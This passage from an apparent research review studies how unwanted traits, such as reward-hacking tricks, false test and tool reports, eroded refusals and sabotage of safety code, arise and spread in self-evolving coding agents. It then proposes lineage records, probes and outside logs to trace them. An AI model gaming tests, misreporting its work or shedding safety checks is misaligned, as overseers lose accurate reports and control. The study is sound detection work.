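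The agents' lineages were short. Most of GEPA's final agents had gone through only one or two accepted rewrites of the file, and tripling the number of proposals to 240 left the median at two, because GEPA kept choosing agents from early in the run. Nobody has yet followed a neutral passenger through dozens of accepted edits. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) reports that a harmful component in a self-modifying coding agent often persisted as the agent kept evolving on clean tasks.

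### Merging lineages

A lineage that loses a passenger normally cannot get it back. GEPA shows the proposer only the agent it is editing. Of 358 edits to agents that had lost a table, one restored it, by repairing a broken file. ShinkaEvolve also shows the proposer other programs from its archive and sometimes asks it to combine two of them. In one set of runs, 27 of 184 lost tables came back this way, and in another, 6 of 233 did. The secret order can return with the table.

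DarwinX, which Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) built at Salesforce, applies recombination to harnesses. Its designers argue that lineages in the DGM never merge, even when they solve different tasks. DarwinX therefore looks for agents with complementary successes and applies the edits from both branches to their common ancestor. It keeps the merged child only if it solves every task that any of its parents solved.

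Such a merge separates a passenger from its driver if it carries over only the driver. Suppose one lineage gained a better search tool, and a later edit added a line that always reports that the tests passed. A second lineage gained a better way of checking its work. A merge that takes the search tool and the checking step but skips the later edit produces a child with both drivers and without the passenger. If the line arrived in the same edit as the search tool, a merge that copies whole edits can't separate them. Edit size plays the role of distance on a chromosome in the 1974 model.

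Adding up edits also favours passengers more than biological recombination does. A child of two parents gets half of each one's genes, so on average recombination drops as many passengers as it brings in. A merge that applies every edit from both branches gives the child the passengers of both lineages as well as their drivers. DarwinX's acceptance test would not reject such a child for carrying a harmless stray line, since the line doesn't change which tasks the child solves.

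The test is stricter with harmful passengers, because it rejects a merged child that can no longer do even one of the tasks its parents could. Ordinary edits in DarwinX may reduce performance slightly, within a fixed tolerance. Before the system admits a merged child, a language model also reads the records of the child's trials and might detect something that the scores don't reflect. However, DarwinX keeps agents that lose overall, in case one of their edits is useful in a later merge, so a passenger in an abandoned branch can return with that edit.

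### Sharing evidence instead of code

The Mendel Gödel Machine passes experience between lineages without copying code. For some edits, an agent that failed a task sees the record of how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. The failing agent has to work out what the other did better and write its own version. To make these comparisons possible, the system can steer agents towards tasks that others have already failed.

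Only passengers that appear in the record can be passed on this way. An unused test file in the other agent's code never appears there, so it stays behind. A confident closing report does appear, right next to the steps that solved the task, and the model has to identify which of them mattered. Liu and colleagues attach the child only to the lineage of the agent that was edited, so a habit picked up from the other lineage would look like a new mutation in the family tree.

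*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, GEA, that selects two parents at a time and gives each the other's accumulated code changes. Each also receives the other's attempt at a failed task, with the tool-use log and the result. Each parent then produces a child based on its own code. Because the proposer sees code from the other lineage, it can copy passengers that never show up in behaviour.

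Weng and colleagues compared GEA with a version of the DGM that produced the same number of agents. Of the nine tool improvements they listed as having driven progress in their runs, GEA's best agent had eight and the DGM's had five, because the other four had appeared in dead-end branches. GEA's best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, and the DGM's drew on 9. Sharing reduces the interference between lineages that makes asexual populations lose good mutations, but it also nearly doubles the number of agents whose passengers might have reached the final one. The number whose passengers did is unknown, because an agent can be shown a piece of code without inheriting it.

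Sharing can also help remove faults. Weng and colleagues put a bug into one agent's harness and paired the agent with a bug-free relative. Over five trials, the faulty agent's line took an average of 1.4 rounds to repair the bug, compared with 5.0 when it evolved alone. But such a bug causes failures, which give the proposer something to look for. A false report that doesn't lower the score would not stand out when the two agents are compared, and if the relative also solved more tasks, the relative's odd habits might look like part of its success.

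### Reward hacking passed between coding agents

Bacteria inherit genes from their parent cell and can also pick them up from neighbours, a process biologists call horizontal transfer. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) makes a similar distinction between traits that spread by copying whole agents and ideas that spread by persuasion. The best evidence that an unwanted habit can spread horizontally between language-model agents comes from *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026).

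The researchers first trained two small open models as "source" agents, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and one on Gemma-3-12B. They trained them on documents about test environments and then with rewards from a faulty test program. Both learned tricks that made the program report success for code that didn't solve the task. The researchers then gave 14 ordinary models 3, 5 or 10 of the sources' solutions, all of which had passed the faulty tests, and had each model solve a new task. The experiment covered 163 tasks, with three repetitions. A solution counted as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the faulty tests and failed a stricter check. The researchers inspected 400 of the solutions counted as hacks by hand and confirmed all of them.

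| Target model | Hacks after 10 examples from the Qwen-based source | Hacks after 10 examples from the Gemma-based source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Most of the smaller open models stayed close to zero. When the source had gone through only one of the two stages of training, no target exceeded 2.1%, so the targets were not simply inclined to cheat on these tasks. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to how each trick looked. The Qwen-based source's trick looked like ordinary testing code that a team might reuse, while the other source's trick looked unrelated to the task. In Li and colleagues' tables, content that looked purposeful also lasted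 longer.

The habit could spread without code. When the Qwen-based source wrote only plain-language plans, which it could revise after failed tests, all 13 models tested produced some hacks. The rates ranged from 2.0% of tasks for Claude Opus 5 to 40.9% for Llama-3.3-70B, but never exceeded 1.0% with an untrained planner. The habit also spread through a shared memory in which source and target recorded their solutions and test results over 12 rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 then hacked in 28.7% of its solutions and Qwen3-235B in 16.0%, while GPT-5.5 did not hack at all. However, when GPT-5.5 could retry tasks it had first failed, it hacked in 14.5% of cases after 3 examples and 24.9% after 10, though these rates varied a lot between repetitions.

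If an archive scored agents with the same faulty tests, such tricks would raise their scores, and the spread of the tricks among lineages would be direct selection. But the targets in the first experiment copied the trick because it was in the examples. They had received no score before copying it, and none of them had offspring. A behaviour that never helps its carriers become parents could spread in the same way through a shared library of solutions.

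### When a borrowed habit grows

Hu and colleagues also removed the source after the first step. Each target passed its successful solutions to a fresh copy of the same model, for six steps in all. Whether the habit grows or fades along such a chain depends on a quantity like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = kθ₁ / u₀.

Each agent sees k examples. θ₁ is the chance that it hacks after seeing exactly one hacked example, and u₀ is the chance that it passes the tests after seeing none. If a small share x of the examples are hacks, an agent sees one with probability about kx. It therefore produces hacks at a rate of about kxθ₁ and other passing solutions at a rate of about u₀. The share of hacks among the solutions it passes on is then about Rx, where R = kθ₁/u₀. With five examples and a θ₁ of 10%, R is 1.25 for an agent that passes 40% of tasks, so hacking becomes more common. For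 an agent that passes 80%, R is 0.63, so it becomes less common.

On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. On tasks that the target could solve no more than half the time, the hacking habit persisted in several chains and grew in some of those with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hu and colleagues then mixed extra honest solutions into these growing chains. The formula predicted that the habit would stop growing once these extra solutions made up about 53% of the candidates. The habit grew with no extra solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%.

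By the same reasoning, if a harmless habit has no effect on whether a solution passes, u₀ cancels out and R is k times the chance of copying the habit from a single example. An agent that imitates one of its five examples at random has a one in five chance of copying the habit from a given example, so R is 1 and the habit drifts. If the habit is more noticeable than its alternatives, R exceeds 1 and the habit spreads without a driver or any effect on scores.

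Something similar happened with the comments in the hacked code, which no test had scored but which helped the hack get copied. Along Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains, more and more hacks came with a written justification, and a language model rated the justifications as increasingly persuasive. The estimated R on hard tasks was 3.4 (interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the hacked example included a justification, and below 1 when it didn't. Ten examples of code from the end of one of these chains led Qwen3-235B to hack in 87.1% of its solutions, compared with 15.6% for the Gemma-based source that had started the chain.

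Hu and colleagues tested merging by having the source and three clean agents solve the same task, then asking another clean model to write a final version from their solutions. If at least one clean solution had passed the tests, almost no hacks survived. If only the source's solution had passed, the final version often contained the hack, most often with Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A reviewer between one agent and the next multiplies R by its acceptance rate for hacks divided by its acceptance rate for other passing solutions. To bring an R of 3.4 below 1, it would have to accept hacks less than 29% as often as other passing solutions. In a separate experiment with planners and coders, reviewing models blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of these models let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed the faulty tests.

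## When the unwanted behaviour is a side effect of the gain

Linkage does not make neutral passengers accumulate faster if stray changes are equally likely in winning and losing agents. But if the edits that raise the score also tend to cause an unwanted behaviour, an archive that improves faster will collect more of that behaviour.

Suppose that 20% of score-raising edits also make an agent report tests it never ran. A lineage with k score-raising edits then has the false reports with probability 1 − 0.8ᵏ, which is 67% after five edits and 89% after ten. If only 2% of the edits had this side effect, the figures would be 10% and 18%. A behaviour that spread by accident will usually be missing from a second run with the same seed agent, so a developer can avoid it by running the search again. If the behaviour is a common side effect of score-raising edits, the second run would probably produce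 it too.

A single edit can cause both a gain and an unwanted behaviour, which is called pleiotropy. The two can also become associated over generations, if an edit changes how an agent writes its next edits and makes both gains and defects more common among its descendants.

### Safety losses in four parts of an agent

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined how safety changes when agents improve their workflow, memory, tools or language model. One of their main measures was RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code, which a safe agent should refuse.

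The workflow experiment is the closest to an archive, because a search program, AFlow, rewrote the harness and chose among versions by score. It started from a single step that wrote an answer. After 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the agent's accuracy had risen from 81.6% to 93.3%. Its refusal rate on the malicious requests had fallen from 36.3% to 5.6%, although its language model had not changed.

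The harmless-looking evolved workflow had the model write three solutions and then choose one. In one case that Shao and colleagues examined, the choosing step passed over a program that only printed a message and selected one that contacted an attacker's server. The same tendency to select the most complete solution plausibly helps with ordinary programming, so removing the step would also remove some of the gain.

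A rough calculation supports this explanation. If each attempt had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, the old rate, and the choosing step always picked code over a refusal, the workflow would refuse 4.8% of requests, close to the measured 5.6%. But one model's attempts at the same request are far from independent, so something else in the new workflow probably reduced refusals too.

The memory experiment used SE-Agent, which summarises strategies from earlier attempts and gives them to the model in later tasks. After three rounds, the agent solved 60% of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 46%. With the same strategies in its input, it refused 54.4% of the malicious requests, down from 99.4%. Shao and colleagues then added an instruction to treat memories only as references. Refusals rose to 66.9%, so most of the loss remained, and the agent still solved 60% of the programming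 tasks.

Another memory test is better described as direct selection. Agents received invented records of past customer service, sales, medical and financial cases, with the ratings each action had earned. Without these records, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe response. With them, an average of 71.8% of responses were unsafe. For example, agents gave refunds that nobody had asked for. The records showed high ratings for these refunds, so they were favoured directly and not as a side effect of a real improvement.

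In a small test of false tool reports, Shao and colleagues also gave agents 30 tasks that required tools but disabled the tools, so an honest agent could only report failure. With about 1,300 earlier plans in memory, Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result in 73.3% of tasks, up from 63.3% without them, and GPT-4.1 in 70%, up from 60%. Each increase is three tasks, which chance could easily produce. Most of the behaviour occurred even without the memory, so it came from the language model itself.

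The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks. For example, an agent might first write a tool for unpacking a file, then have to unpack a file designed to write outside the intended folder. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In about half of these cases the saved tool was vulnerable, and in the others the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The experiment did not compare these agents with agents that wrote fresh code each time, so it does not show that saving tools made unsafe outcomes more likely.

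The last experiment changed the language model itself. In Absolute Zero, a model sets itself programming problems and trains on its attempts to solve them. Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in this training data, yet safety fell in all four models they tested. A coding model with 7 billion parameters gave safe answers to 70.5% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark before self-training and 63.5% afterwards.

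They then trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions from the same process, without reinforcement learning, and the share of safe answers fell further, to 52.25%. They suggest that the main cause is optimisation pressure rather than bad data. The comparison shows at least that the loss does not require reinforcement learning, since imitating harmless solutions was enough to cause it.

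| Part improved | Model weights | Task performance | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (AFlow) | Frozen | 81.6% → 93.3% on HumanEval | 36.3% → 5.6% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Frozen | 46.0% → 60.0% on 50 SWE-bench tasks | 99.4% → 54.4% |
| Language model (Absolute Zero, 7B coding model) | Changed | 19.9% → 31.7% on LiveCodeBench | 31.3% → 0.6% |

Only the workflow and memory results apply directly to archives in which the harness evolves. These results are before-and-after comparisons, so they cannot by themselves rule out that a stray edit, made alongside the useful one, caused the unwanted behaviour. For AFlow, the choosing step makes pleiotropy the more likely explanation.

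### Harmless experience and a frozen model

A later study gives better evidence that useful memories cause the loss. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents collect experience only from ordinary web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. All seven language models became less safe, although their weights were frozen. With GPT-4o, the share of harmful browser tasks that succeeded rose from 37% to 51%.

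Long inputs can make models behave worse regardless of content, so the researchers also tested the models with extra instructions of the same length in place of the memories. With these instructions, GPT-4o completed 38% of the harmful tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 48% with neither addition, 64% with the memories and 49% with the extra instructions. The content of the memories evidently caused the increase. Giving GPT-4o more memories at a time made it even less safe.

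Zhao and colleagues also read cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories described how to carry out a task, such as opening something and putting an object inside, and contained nothing about when to refuse. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly helped the agent format its commands correctly. The agent had previously failed at the harmful task because its output was invalid. This is close to the simplest form of pleiotropy, since correct formatting helps with harmless and harmful tasks alike.

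Memories can also carry true passengers. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studies agents that save successful procedures as reusable skills and encounter some malicious tasks. Saving skills increased harm on malicious tasks in 17 of 21 combinations of agent and method, and improved performance on harmless tasks in 15. One successful run could put a useful workflow and an unsafe step into the same skill. This is linkage, because an editor could delete the unsafe step and keep the workflow. The agents wrote unsafe skills in all 21 combinations but caused harm in a new session in only 15, because a saved skill has no effect unless an agent retrieves and uses it.

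The problem persists in newer models. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna as personal assistants that could rewrite their operating instructions, memory handling or tools, and paired each evolving agent with a counterpart that could not change itself. The agents changed in response to ordinary requests, such as those calling for more efficient or more complete work. Later tasks tested whether habits learned from these requests caused harm elsewhere, for instance by leading an agent to disclose private information to someone who didn't need it.

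Das and colleagues found such failures for all three models and all three kinds of change, while the unchanged counterparts remained safe. But they had searched for this pattern, revising each task up to five times until the evolving agent failed and its counterpart did not. The benchmark therefore shows that ordinary improvements can have harmful side effects in recent models, but not how often they do in normal use.

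### Emergent misalignment and changed weights

The best-known example of a narrow change with broad side effects comes from fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code when asked for help with programming. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the models then also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It mostly did not appear when the training examples contained the same code but requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the side effect depended on the context in which the model learned to write the code.

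In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect after reward hacking. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those tricks worked. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, including trying to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated.

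These broader behaviours are closer to hitchhiking than the cheating is, since the rewards favoured only the cheating. But the link between them is pleiotropy, because the same weight updates produced both.

*Conditional misalignment* examines several common countermeasures, such as mixing harmless examples into the training data or training on harmless examples afterwards. The models then appear safe in standard evaluations, but the broad misalignment returns when the questions contain cues from the original training. A side effect can therefore survive a repair and go unnoticed in tests that do not resemble the training that produced it.

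None of these results applies directly to the DGM, whose language model stays frozen. But if a developer had trained that model on tasks that reward cheating, unwanted edits could become more common in all lineages, because the same model may also propose the edits.

Something similar can happen without training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studies whether examples of one narrow bad behaviour in a model's input lead to bad answers to unrelated, harmless questions. It finds that harmful examples alone are not sufficient, and that the effect also depends on whether the prompt presents the answer as a continuation of them. An agent can inherit examples in its prompts or memory, so the effect could occur in a harness even if the model is frozen. It is uncertain whether the few stray examples in an evolved harness would ever be enough to cause it.

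### How mutator genes spread

Some inherited changes affect how later changes arise. In bacteria, a mutator is a cell with an unusually high mutation rate, often because a gene for repairing errors in its DNA is defective. Mutators can persist even though most of the extra mutations are neutral or harmful, because they also produce more of the rare beneficial mutations, and without recombination the defective repair gene remains linked to each one.

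Suppose that mutators make up a share x of the population and produce beneficial mutations m times as often as other cells. If all beneficial mutations have the same chance of spreading, the probability that the next successful one arises in a mutator is

mx / (mx + 1 − x).

If mutators are 1% of the population and mutate 100 times as fast as other cells (m = 100), the driver mutation has about a 50% chance of arising in a mutator. An ordinary neutral passenger carried by 1% of cells would have only a 1% chance of being in the cell where the driver arises. The broken repair gene doesn't help the cell grow, so it still spreads by hitchhiking, but it helped produce the driver by raising the mutation rate.

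François Taddei, John Maynard Smith and colleagues modelled this process in 1997. In their simulations of large asexual populations in a new environment, mutators could speed up adaptation and spread together with the beneficial mutations they had produced. In the same year, Paul Sniegowski, Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski reported the process in *E. coli* that had evolved in the laboratory for 10,000 generations. Mutators had arisen spontaneously and taken over in three of the 12 populations they examined. The other nine had adapted without mutators taking over.

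The advantage also tends to be temporary. A population in a new environment can benefit from many different mutations, but once it has most of them, a mutator's extra mutations do little except harm. Recombination also weakens the advantage, because it separates the broken repair gene from the beneficial mutations.

### Agents that edit their own improvement procedure

In *Hyperagents*, the successor to the DGM, each agent contains a task agent, which does the scored work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both. Edits can therefore change the meta agent's prompts, memory, error handling and number of model calls.

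A mutator in such a system might be an edit that skips a check before saving changes, or one that tells the meta agent to rewrite more code at once. Suppose a careful meta agent adds a driver to 5% of its children and an unscored defect to 2%, while a bold one adds a driver to 15% and a defect to 20%. If one parent in ten is bold, the next driver has a 25% chance of arising in a bold parent's child, in which case that child's descendants inherit the bold procedure along with the gain. After ten more edits, a bold lineage has an 89% chance of having acquired at least one defect, compared with 18% for a careful one.

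This is consistent with the earlier result that neutral edits become fixed at the rate μ at which they arise, whatever the strength of selection, because a mutator raises μ itself. Selection for gains would indirectly favour agents that make more changes of every kind, so archives that improve faster could also collect more neutral defects.

Bold edits would also break more children. In bacteria, such damage is the main disadvantage of being a mutator. The parent-selection rule in *Hyperagents*, like the DGM's, does not count broken children, so this disadvantage would be smaller there than under the HGM's rule.

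Zhang and colleagues measured how well meta agents produce better agents. They evolved agents on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then froze the resulting meta agents and had each produce up to 50 new agents for an unfamiliar task, which was grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They measured the gain in accuracy from the starting agent to the best new one and took the median over five runs.

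| What came from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 points |
| Task agent only | 10.0 points |
| Meta agent only | 62.0 points |
| Both | 63.0 points |

Part of the gain came from learning to answer in the required format, which the starting agents failed to do. Even so, meta agents clearly differ in how well they produce improvements, and their descendants inherit the difference. A mutator effect needs this variation, but it also requires the better meta agents to produce more defects, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure. A mutator effect on misbehaviour is therefore still a prediction.

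Their logs do contain an edit that affects the size of later changes. One meta agent added code that checks how many rounds remain. The code recommends fundamental changes to the agent's reasoning and architecture when more than five rounds are left, and bug fixes and cautious adjustments near the end. This resembles a gene that raises the mutation rate early in a run and lowers it later. It might well be sensible, since a large mistake is easier to correct early on, but a defect introduced early would also be passed on to the most descendants.

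In a preliminary experiment, agents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, and the newest agent's code made the choice in each round. The rule started as random choice. The average score was 0.491 with evolved rules, 0.428 with random choice throughout and 0.532 with the usual fixed rule, but these differences were not statistically significant. Some evolved rules favoured recently created agents, which are also the most likely to carry a recent edit to the rule. Such an edit could spread without improving any agent's score. Some animal genes spread in a similar way, by getting into more than the usual half of the offspring.

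### Would a capable proposer repair the damage?

Unlike a random mutation, a language model can inspect its work, so a good proposer should notice when a useful edit has an unwanted effect and remove that effect. If proposers improve faster than side effects accumulate, the association between gains and defects might weaken or reverse. The fall in AIDE²'s reward hacking suggests that this can happen.

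*Hyperagents* offers some support. In one case, an agent accepted 99% of the papers it reviewed and was right only 49% of the time. A meta agent had written code to detect such one-sided answers, and accuracy rose to 63% after a correction. In another case, accuracy fell from 61% to 52% after an edit made the reviewer too lenient. The meta agent recorded which phrases in the prompt had probably caused the drop and wrote stricter criteria. However, both faults lowered the score, so the meta agent had a reason to look for them.

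The frozen-model experiments suggest that such side effects do not usually disappear by themselves. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, no model returned to its original level of safety as it gathered more experience, and safety continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps. These agents added to their memories rather than rewriting their whole harness, so a proposer with more freedom might do better, though it would still need some reason to look for the problem.

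Telling a model what to look for can help a great deal. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked models to turn the projects into tools. Qwen3-235B refused in 7.3% of cases, and in 69.0% when the prompt told it to assess safety first and refuse unsafe projects. The model could evidently detect many of the problems but rarely did so unprompted. A similar instruction helped much less in AFlow's workflow, where adding a sentence about avoiding harmful solutions to the choosing step raised refusals only from 5.6% to 13.1%, far below the original 36.3%.

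Stricter checks before accepting an edit can block improvements as well as harmful changes. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards reduced the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but increased the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The checks agreed with results on new tasks only about 56% of the time, so they seem to have prevented harm largely by accepting fewer changes rather than by filtering out the harmful ones.

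A repair can also be lost later, because selection does not protect one that leaves the score unchanged. In the experiments with hidden marks, two proposers dropped an idle safety check in roughly one rewrite in ten. At that rate, about half of all lineages would lose the check within five to seven accepted rewrites of its file, if acceptance did not depend on the check. The improvement that caused the original problem raises the score, so selection would keep favouring it after the repair was gone.

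## What a lineage record must contain

Suppose that the best agent in an archive reports tests it never ran. Its code doesn't show whether an ancestor gained this behaviour together with a useful tool, whether the proposer wrote it only recently, or whether it came from another lineage. An investigator can answer such questions only if the system kept records during the run. The most useful fields are these:

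| Field | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Parent, or all parents of a merged agent | Whether a trait came by descent or from another lineage |
| Exact edit | Stray lines that arrived with a useful change |
| Stated purpose of the edit | Changes that have nothing to do with that purpose |
| Every score, with its list of tasks | Lucky scores, and scores that are not comparable |
| Discarded children | Habits of the proposer |
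| Shared memory that the agent read or wrote | Behaviour copied from outside the lineage |
| Version of the language model | Changes that came from the model and not from an edit |
| Results of behaviour probes | Traits that the score ignores |

A behaviour probe is a test whose result doesn't count towards the score. For example, the investigator might switch off an agent's tools and see whether it admits that it can't do the task. If the system used the results to choose parents, the behaviour would come under selection.

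A lineage record must contain each edit itself, not just its stated purpose. In the DGM's main run, the edits that produced nodes 6 and 24 were both meant to let agents change part of a file. Node 24 got a command that replaces one exact piece of text. Node 6 got two new editing modes, plus a check that rejects an edit if it changes too much of the file's first or last three lines. Zhang and colleagues note that different versions of the same feature can perform very differently.

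A lineage record must list the tasks behind each score because systems don't test all agents equally. A DGM score can be based on as few as 10 tasks or as many as 200, so some scores are much noisier than others.

### Why discarded children matter

*HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the HGM for planning tasks. It writes up to three children for each chosen parent, adds the best-scoring one to the archive and discards the others.

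Suppose that 27% of the children in such an archive have a stray line that their parents lacked. The proposer might write this line into 27% of all children, with no effect on which child wins. Or it might write the line into only 10% of them, but a child with the line always beats children without it. At least one of three children then has the line 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the time. The archive looks the same in both cases, but 27% of the discarded children have the line in the first case and only about 1.5% in the second.

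Proposers sometimes repeat themselves. In the HGM's search on a shopping task, Paul and colleagues found that 41.8% of edits addressed the same combination of problems as an earlier edit in the tree. They sorted the problems into only seven categories, so two such edits could contain different code.

The record should also include broken children. The DGM discarded 39 of its 80 new agents in the SWE-bench run. If a line were much more common among those 39 than among the stored agents, it might be one reason an agent can't edit code.

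Even a complete record of discarded child agents doesn't show whether a line helped the agents carrying it get selected or just came with something else that did. Distinguishing the two requires an experiment on the edit that introduced the line.

### Finding where a trait began

To find a trait's origin, an investigator probes agents in different parts of the family tree, works out which ancestors had the trait, and looks for the first edit after which it appears. In the invented tree below, nine agents descend from agent 0, the seed. The table shows two possible runs with this tree. In each run, four agents contain a line that always reports passing tests.

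| Agent | Parent | Has the line in run 1 | Has the line in run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | no | no |
| 2 | 0 | no | no |
| 3 | 1 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | no | no |
| 5 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 6 | 3 | yes | no |
| 7 | 5 | yes | yes |
| 8 | 2 | no | yes |
| 9 | 4 | no | yes |

The investigator might begin with the agents that have no children (6, 7, 8 and 9). In run 1, only agents 6 and 7 of these have the line. The simplest history is a single gain in agent 3, their latest common ancestor. Any other history needs at least two changes, such as a gain in agent 1 and a loss in agent 4. Probes confirm the single gain, since agent 1 lacks the line and agent 3 has it. The edit that produced agent 3 therefore introduced the line, and the other carriers inherited it.

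In run 2, the same method first gives the wrong answer. Agents 7, 8 and 9 have the line and agent 6 doesn't, so the simplest history is that the seed had it and agent 6 lost it. But a probe shows that the seed lacks it. Three gains are then as simple as two gains and a loss, so the investigator has to probe the agents in between. Agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 lack the line and agent 5 has it. The line therefore arose three times, with the edits that produced agents 5, 8 and 9, and only agent 7 inherited it.

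The line is in 40% of the agents in both runs. But when the parent lacked it, the proposer added it in one of six edits in run 1 and three of eight in run 2. Run 1 is a candidate for hitchhiking if agent 3 also had a driver. Run 2 looks more like biased mutation, unless the agents copied the line from one another through a merge or a shared memory. A record with only one parent per agent would show such copies as new origins.

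Geneticists who study bacteria make the same distinction. *SNPPar*, a program for analysing bacterial genomes, looks for mutations that arose independently in several lineages, rather than those that arose once and passed to descendants. Repeated origins can be a sign of selection but are weak evidence on their own. *Gene flow and introgression are pervasive forces* reports that more than half of the repeated variants in bacterial core genomes are at sites where mutations don't change a protein and selection is weak.

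The number of origins also determines how much we can learn from the carriers' scores. *PowerBacGWAS* found that, in one bacterial species, detecting variants with 50 to 100 origins took half as large a sample as detecting equally common variants with one to five. The four carriers in run 1 are closer to one observation than to four, because they may all share the rest of agent 3's code.

In a long lineage, testing the middle ancestor first and then repeatedly halving the remaining stretch saves work. Four tests are enough to find the responsible edit among 16, provided the lineage gained the trait once and never lost it.

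### How many probes a rare behaviour needs

If an agent shows a behaviour on a share p of tasks, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent probes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a behaviour that appears on 2% of tasks, this chance reaches 95% at 149 probes per agent, or 1,490 for all ten agents in the example. Reaching 95% takes 29 probes per agent if the behaviour appears on 10% of tasks, and 2,995 if it appears on 0.1%.

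Too few probes can also distort the history. An agent that shows the behaviour on 2% of tasks has a 36% chance of showing it on none of 50 probes. If this happened to agent 5 in run 1, agent 7 would look like a second origin of the behaviour.

If the language model already shows the behaviour occasionally in the seed agent, a single sighting isn't enough and the investigator has to compare rates. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 1% rate takes about 2,300 probes per agent for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference. If the behaviour comes from a recognisable line of code, searching the stored edits for that line takes far less work.

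### Comparing an agent's statements with an outside log

Probes for false tool reports need a reliable record of which tools ran, and agents' own accounts are often wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In one trial in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), an agent stated that a suspicious file had never run, although independent logs recorded 19 executions.

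The record of a session usually comes from the harness, which is the part that evolves in an archive. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A harness can seal its record with a hash chain, a series of checksums that exposes later changes, but this doesn't make the entries true. When the researchers gave one harness such a seal and made it omit or invent messages as it ran, the seal still verified in all 28 runs.

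Careful reading only partly helped to identify altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records. One language model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. A majority of three human readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

A second log outside the harness worked much better. One part copied every message between the harness and the language model, and another listed every process that started and every file that changed. A program then compared this log with the harness's own record, counting messages missing from the record as omissions and messages found only in the record as inventions or alterations. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The outside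 log needed to be only slightly larger than the records it checked, though the researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much space.

The process log was as important as the message log. In another test, a harness changed failing test results to passing ones before the model saw them, so the message log also contained the false results. The process log still held the exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change.

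With such a log, an investigator can check whether each tool call an agent mentions happened. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar system, which keeps its logs in a directory the agent can't write to. The system can catch an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when it had requested Ashburn.

The DGM's hallucination experiment lacked this separation, because the markers that node 114 removed came from code that the agents could edit.

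### Direct tracking and inherited markers

A system can record parentage directly or rebuild it later from markers that agents inherit. Direct tracking adds each new agent to a family tree and links it to its parent. *Analysis of Phylogeny Tracking Algorithms for Serial and Multiprocess Applications* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Dolson, 2024) shows that adding an agent takes the same short time however large the tree is. Memory use grows with the number of births, so large simulations often delete lineages that have died out. Doing the same in an archive would delete the records of discarded children. With direct tracking, losing one link can also separate a whole branch from the rest of the tree.

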